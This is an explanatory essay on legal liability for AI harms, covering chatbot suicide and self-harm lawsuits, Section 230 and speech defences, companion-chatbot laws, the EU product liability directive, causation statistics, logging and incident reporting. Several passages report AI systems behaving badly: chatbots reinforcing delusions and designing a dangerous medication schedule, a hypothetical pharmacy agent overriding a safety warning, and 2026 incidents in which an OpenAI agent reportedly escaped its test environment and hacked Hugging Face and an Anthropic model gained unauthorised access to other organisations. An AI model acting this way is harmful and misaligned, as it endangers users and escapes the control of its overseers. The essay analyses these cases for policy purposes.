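Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. People who are already ill are more likely to confide in one. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Most of them would probably have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

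A plaintiff's earlier illness does not excuse a company, because the law protects fragile people too, but it does make it harder to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm. One plaintiff, a Californian with bipolar disorder, says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His lawyers must separate the harm ChatGPT added from the harm his illness would have caused alone. Causation is easier to prove when the harm is physical. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors know what can happen when a patient reduces such a medicine, so the chat log and medical records might settle most of the dispute over causation.

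Chatbots also give different answers to the same prompt, which makes a defect harder to prove. The log shows what the user read, but the company can rerun the prompt, get a harmless answer and call the original a rare accident. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 500 messages from people in crisis. A test of ten such messages would find nothing wrong 98% of the time, yet a user who sent 500 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Experts therefore need to run the same conversation many times and report how often the model fails.

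A fair test of the chatbot would require the version the user had, with its instructions, safety filters and stored memories of that user. That version may no longer be available. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o several times and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A court can order a company to preserve old versions once somebody sues, but the first lawsuit over a death may come a year later. A legal duty to keep each released version for several years would solve the problem at modest cost, since storing a model is far cheaper than training one.

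### Section 230 and the model's own words

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. ChatGPT's answers to Adam Raine came from OpenAI's own model, so on a plain reading OpenAI was at least partly responsible for them. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said it does not cover such text.

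The opposing argument is that a model learns from other people's writing and answers a user's prompt, so the company only supplies a tool. Courts have long protected search engines that show excerpts from websites, and a chatbot that repeats a web page almost word for word does something similar. The argument is much less convincing for advice given to one person over months of conversation, because nobody outside the company wrote that advice. On Character.AI, users could write a character's name and description, but Garcia alleged that the company's model determined most of what the character said.

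Whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies is less settled than some reports suggest. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, states that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. But Judge Conway did not rule on it in *Garcia*, where the defendants relied on the First Amendment, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) treats it as an open question in the coordinated cases.

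### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters said. It compared Garcia's case to failed suits over music, films and video games, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) shows. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model.

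AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling mistaken, and *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, supports an immediate appeal. The critics have a strong point about readers, because a state that forbade chatbots to criticise its governor would be censoring what people may read, whether or not a human had chosen each word. Higher courts will therefore probably give chatbot answers some protection.

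Protected speech can still lead to liability. A counsellor, for example, works entirely in words and can be liable for careless advice. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed a rock song for their son's suicide, partly because the singer had addressed the public at large. A chatbot's reply resembles counselling more than a song because it is addressed to one person, sometimes after that person has told the chatbot about a plan to die.

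The two defences also conflict, because a company that calls its chatbot's answers its own expression may lose Section 230's protection, as TikTok did in *Anderson*. Character.AI avoided the conflict by relying on its users' right to listen.

### Companion chatbot laws

Legislators have begun to write specific duties into law, so that plaintiffs need not argue about what counts as a defect. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not customer service bots or most video game characters. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. To run the chatbot, the operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services.

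If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes small claims worth bringing, but the plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused the injury, which is the hardest step. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires similar notices and crisis protocols but leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day without having to find an injured user.

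SB 243's protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives a company some reason not to find out users' ages. A reminder every three hours may do little for a teenager who is attached to a character and already knows it is software. OpenAI could have reported more than 100 referrals for Adam Raine alone, so the yearly count of referrals has the same weakness that Stigler found in the Federal Trade Commission's count of inspections.

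### What the companies changed

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. Because the company had so many young users, this was a much bigger concession than a warning label. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a post about users in distress that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its software detects signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. It has since begun estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it can apply stricter rules to minors.

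The lawsuits probably hastened these changes, but they were not the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from both companies in September 2025, and California passed SB 243 the same month.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from its newer model, GPT-5, than from GPT-4o. The company's own evaluation measured answers, and nobody has yet shown that fewer users came to harm. To show this, an outside researcher would need to know how users fared before and after the change, but chat logs record only what users typed.

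The changes may also become evidence. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, though they may allow it if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. If the Raines persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, they may be able to show a jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced five months after their son died.

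## When an AI failure cannot be traced to one company or one cause

The families suing OpenAI at least know whose chatbot their relatives used. Many AI products combine the work of several companies, so an injured person may not know which company made the mistake, or whether the product caused the injury.

### One recommendation from four companies

Suppose an online pharmacy in Europe offers an AI agent that answers customers' questions and places their orders. One company trained the underlying model. A second adapted it for health advice and sells it to pharmacies. The pharmacy put its own brand on the agent and instructed it to keep answers short. A fourth company supplies a tool the agent uses to check whether two medicines are safe together. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks for something for her sore knee. The agent runs the check, recommends ibuprofen and orders it. Ibuprofen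 makes bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners, and nine days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

If an AI product recommends a painkiller to a woman who takes blood thinners and she starts bleeding, her doctor will see the bleeding but may not connect it to the product. Blood thinners can cause bleeding on their own, so the doctor may record a known side effect and never ask who recommended the painkiller.

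Suppose she does suspect the agent and obtains the log. It shows that the checking tool returned a warning and that the agent recommended ibuprofen anyway. The tool's maker had changed the format of its warnings two weeks earlier, and the second company had tested the agent only with the old format. The pharmacy's instruction to be brief may also have led the agent to leave the warning out. The developer reruns the question on its own model and gets a safe answer. Each company can show that its part passed its own tests. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may come from how the parts interact and appear only in use, and that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons. Asking the agent why it ignored the warning wouldn't establish the cause, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but false.

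The contracts then divide the responsibility. The developer's terms forbid medical use without human review, the second company's contract makes the pharmacy responsible for testing, and the toolmaker's licence excludes all liability. The pharmacy states on its website that the agent does not give medical advice.

If the second company had downloaded a model with public weights, the developer might not know that the pharmacy existed, would have no logs, and could not correct or switch off the copy. The second company might also have weakened the model's safety training while adapting it. But experts could rerun a model with public weights years later, whereas a developer may withdraw a closed model before anyone sues.

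### A 30% higher risk

Other customers may have been harmed too, without any sign of it in their individual records. Suppose 100,000 people on blood thinners use the agent in a year. Without it, 1,000 of them would have had a serious bleed. With it, 1,300 do. The agent has apparently caused 300 injuries, but nobody can tell which 300. For a patient who knows only that she used the agent, the chance that it caused her bleed is

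(1.3 − 1) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23%

In general, if a product multiplies the risk of a harm by *R*, the probability that it caused a given case of that harm is (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*. This exceeds 50%, as the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard requires, only if the product more than doubles the risk. In 1995 a US appeals court applied this arithmetic to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, and required evidence that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

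With no other evidence, all 1,300 patients would lose, and the companies would pay nothing for 300 injuries. If the agent had raised the number of cases to 2,100, the probability would be 52%. All 2,100 patients could then win, including 1,000 who would have bled anyway. Shavell's proposal to make a company pay in proportion to the probability avoids both errors. Each of the 1,300 patients would receive 23% of her losses, and the payments would add up to the cost of 300 injuries.

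The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The agent caused the whole increase. If sicker people were more likely to use it, some of the extra bleeds would have happened anyway.
- The average applies to the patient in question, who has no known trait that makes her risk unusual.
- The agent protected nobody. If it prevented 200 bleeds by catching other dangerous combinations and caused 500, the total would still be 1,300, but the probability would be 500 ÷ 1,300, or 38%.
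- The agent added new cases and did not just make inevitable ones happen sooner. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the late 1980s that the formula can understate the probability of causation if a product does the latter.

Better records can change the answer. Suppose the logs show that the agent recommended ibuprofen to 10,000 of the 100,000 customers. About 100 of them would have bled anyway, so if all 300 extra cases are in this group, it has about 400 cases. The probability that the agent's recommendation caused the bleeding is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%, for the patients in this group who bled, and zero for everyone else. The customer with the sore knee would then have a strong case.

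A small pharmacy that expects 10 bleeds a year and sees 13 has learned almost nothing, because chance alone would produce 13 or more about one year in five. Someone has to combine figures from many pharmacies to see the pattern.

### Penalties without an identified victim

A regulator can act on harm like this without determining which customers would have bled anyway. A penalty of $5,000 for each unsafe recommendation, the maximum per violation that New Mexico applied to Meta, would total $50 million for 10,000 recommendations. A law could also require the pharmacy to test the agent whenever one of the agent's tools changes. An inspector could prove a breach from the testing records, even if no customer had been injured.

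The disadvantage is that such a penalty may not match the harm. It would be the same whether customers ignored all 10,000 bad recommendations or 300 people ended up in hospital after following them, and those patients would receive nothing. A duty to test may also produce paperwork instead of proper testing, as Temu's risk assessment showed, so inspectors should test the agent themselves too.

### The EU's new product liability rules

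The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses much of the customer's problem. It updates rules from 1985. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whereas plaintiffs in the American chatbot cases still have to argue that it is one. Liability is strict, so the customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

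She also does not have to work out who made the mistake before she sues. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because it sold the agent under its own name, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it chose to include. The second company is also liable, and the developer and the toolmaker may be liable if their components made the agent defective. She can recover the whole amount from any liable company, which can then seek a share from the others. None of them can use a contract to escape liability to her.

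To win, she has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each step easier:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require them to present it in an understandable form.
2. If a company withholds that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a relevant safety rule.
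3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Bleeding is what one would expect from giving ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner.
4. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

All of these presumptions are rebuttable, like the presumption of employment for platform workers. They should solve the problem of the four companies, because she only has to show that the agent as a whole was unsafe. Courts must also consider how a product can be expected to behave when connected to other products, which covers the changed warning format. But the fourth step would probably not help a patient whose only evidence is the 23% figure, because 23% is hard to call "likely".

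The pharmacy could still argue that she was injured by advice rather than by a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing bad health advice is not a defective product. A reader had hurt her foot after following an Austrian newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The pharmacy's case looks different because its agent is software and ordered the tablets as well as recommending them, but no court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

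The directive also covers only death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is therefore not liable under the directive for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. If the pharmacy's agent had ordered 400 packets by mistake, the customer would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive would not help rejected job applicants either. A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes that defence.

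Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier is not engaged in a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights would probably be exempt. A company that publishes them to attract customers might not be, because under the directive free supply can be commercial. In either case, a company that downloads the model, adapts it and sells it is liable for defects in the original.

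EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Customers in Austria may therefore have to wait for rights that exist elsewhere in the EU.

### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for lawsuits that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's behavior. The pharmacy's customer would still have had to prove that the recommendation caused her bleed, so the proposal would have helped her little. It would have helped people who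 had lost money or suffered discrimination more, because national laws on fault can cover those harms.

To simplify EU law, the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if one explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force.

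Kokalari's argument is a reasonable case against more duties for developers, but it does not address compensation. A fine under the AI Act goes to the public budget, not to the person in hospital. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because a kitchen fire is easy to trace to an exploding charger without an expert, while harm from an AI product can be harder to trace. New liability rules would need to specify who pays and make it easier to prove that the AI product caused the harm.

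Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development, because of two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. These organisations could not claim under the new product rules, which only allow claims by individuals.

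### Joint liability and market shares

Making each company liable for the whole amount protects the customer if the second company goes bankrupt. It also leaves the argument about the warning format to companies that have the records and can afford experts. Reed and colleagues object to putting the full burden on one party, because it would be liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. They would instead divide responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The two ideas are compatible, because the companies can divide the cost that way after one of them has paid the customer. But a small pharmacy might struggle to recover anything from a large developer, especially if it gave up the right to try in its contract.

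Harm can also be hard to trace to one company when many sell the same product. Judith Sindell alleged that she developed cancer because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

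This approach does not fit the four companies behind the pharmacy's agent. They did different jobs, and the developer's share of the market for models is unrelated to how much the checking tool contributed to the bleed. The approach would fit better if the customer had consulted several pharmacies' agents and could not remember which one had recommended ibuprofen.

Market-share liability suits AI models less well than batches of the same drug, because models can fail at different rates. Suppose one agent has 60% of the market and gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, while its only competitor has 40% and does so ten times in 10,000. If each company's customers use their agent equally often, the larger company is responsible for about 13% of the dangerous advice, but market-share liability would charge it for 60% of the harm. A court could correct for this by testing both agents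 and weighting their market shares by how often they fail.

*Sindell* also concerned which company was responsible, and the drug's dangers were easier to establish because one rare cancer linked to DES hardly ever occurred in young women who had not been exposed to it. Stomach bleeds are common, so dividing the damages between the pharmacies would not show that any of their agents had caused this one.

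### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, the customer does not have to prove that the pharmacy tested too little, but she still has to show causation unless a court presumes it. Strict liability also gives the four companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. As in Shavell's model, that incentive weakens if few victims sue or the companies cannot pay.

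Compulsory insurance would help ensure that liable companies could pay, as California's rules for ride-hailing did for drivers. An insurer might also require good logs and charge more for agents that often fail. But the insurance would be hard to price, because there are few past claims and insurers rely on losses being spread out, whereas a single faulty update could injure customers of hundreds of pharmacies on the same day. The new directive does not require insurance, though the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030.

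Health insurers could be more useful than liability insurers. They pay for hospital treatment and may know which medicines each patient takes, so they could notice 300 extra bleeds that no single pharmacy would see. The directive also allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over an injured person's right to compensation.

A fund may be the fairest solution when statistics show that a product causes injuries but nobody can prove which ones. Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. A fund for AI health agents could work similarly, but somebody would first need enough evidence to decide which injuries to list.

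### Logs under the AI Act

Most of these legal tools require someone to have kept the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs, generally for at least six months. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

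| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Logging for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting of serious incidents by providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but the high-risk classification it depends on starts later |
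| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The logging duty for the pharmacy's agent begins in August 2028 if the agent counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, but may never apply if it counts as customer service software. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the three years an injured person has to sue under the product liability rules. A customer who learns after a year why she bled could find that the pharmacy has lawfully deleted the log.

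Different regulators may also supervise different parts of the supply chain. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and it has exclusive power over a system built on one if the same company or group of companies made both. The pharmacy's agent and its model come from unrelated companies, so a national authority would generally supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model. If the regulators did not share what they knew, both might miss a failure that arose from the interaction between the agent and the model.

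### Incident reports

Incident reports are supposed to help regulators see patterns that no single victim could. The European Commission (*AI Act*, 2025) has published draft guidance and a template for providers of high-risk systems to use when reporting incidents. Under the Act, however, a provider must report only once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Each of the four companies in the pharmacy case could truthfully say that it had not established any such link. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent acts against a safety warning, whether or not anyone is hurt. Robotaxi companies already have a similar duty to report crashes before anyone has decided who was at fault.

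California and New York have laws for the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims.

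New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to file a report. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

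Neither law would apply to the pharmacy's agent. To count as a catastrophe under New York's law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and it must involve something like a biological weapon, an autonomous crime or a model escaping control. Three hundred bleeds spread over a year of ordinary conversations would not qualify, even though they hurt far more than 50 people.

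The thresholds were also too high to cover a more dramatic case. California concluded that the hack of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

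In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. By 6 December it was still assessing their replies. Investigations could open the same month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It largely exempts testing before a product is on the market, and both incidents reportedly happened during tests.

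In these cases, regulators knew which companies were involved and that something had gone wrong, but had difficulty determining whether their laws applied. There is therefore little evidence so far of how well the reporting laws would work for an obscure failure in a chain of four companies.

New York is still building its capacity to use the reports. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The act exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it keeps victims from learning that a model has failed before. *New York Could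 Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would help officials spot patterns while keeping the reports confidential.

### Cost, privacy and public weights

Companies object that record-keeping is expensive. Securing the records, reviewing incidents and proving compliance cost much more than storage, since the text of a million 10,000-word conversations takes up only about 60 gigabytes. Those larger costs weigh most on small companies. The EU has simplified some paperwork for small and medium-sized businesses. The American laws avoid the problem by covering only developers of the largest models, but they leave out the second company and the pharmacy, which would hold much of the evidence.

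Privacy is a more serious objection, since the pharmacy's log contains the customer's medicines. Keeping every conversation for three years so that a few people can sue would expose everyone else to leaks and police requests. A compromise is to delete the conversation early but keep a shorter technical record for longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a record called "decision–action lineage", which follows information from its source to the agent's action and logs each handoff between agents. If the pharmacy's record also covered handoffs between the agent and its tools, it would show that the checking tool sent a warning, which version of the agent received it, and that the agent ordered ibuprofen anyway, and it would not need the rest of the conversation. Even this record would reveal that somebody took a blood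 thinner, so the pharmacy would have to store it under a code and limit who could look up the name.

Developers who publish their models' weights cannot log what happens on other people's computers. If the law made them pay for every failure of every copy, many would stop publishing, and researchers and small companies would lose models they can inspect and adapt. A better rule would require whoever runs the model for customers to keep logs, and require the publisher to test the model before release and disclose its known weaknesses. In the pharmacy case, the second company would then keep the log and could not claim ignorance of a weakness the developer had disclosed.
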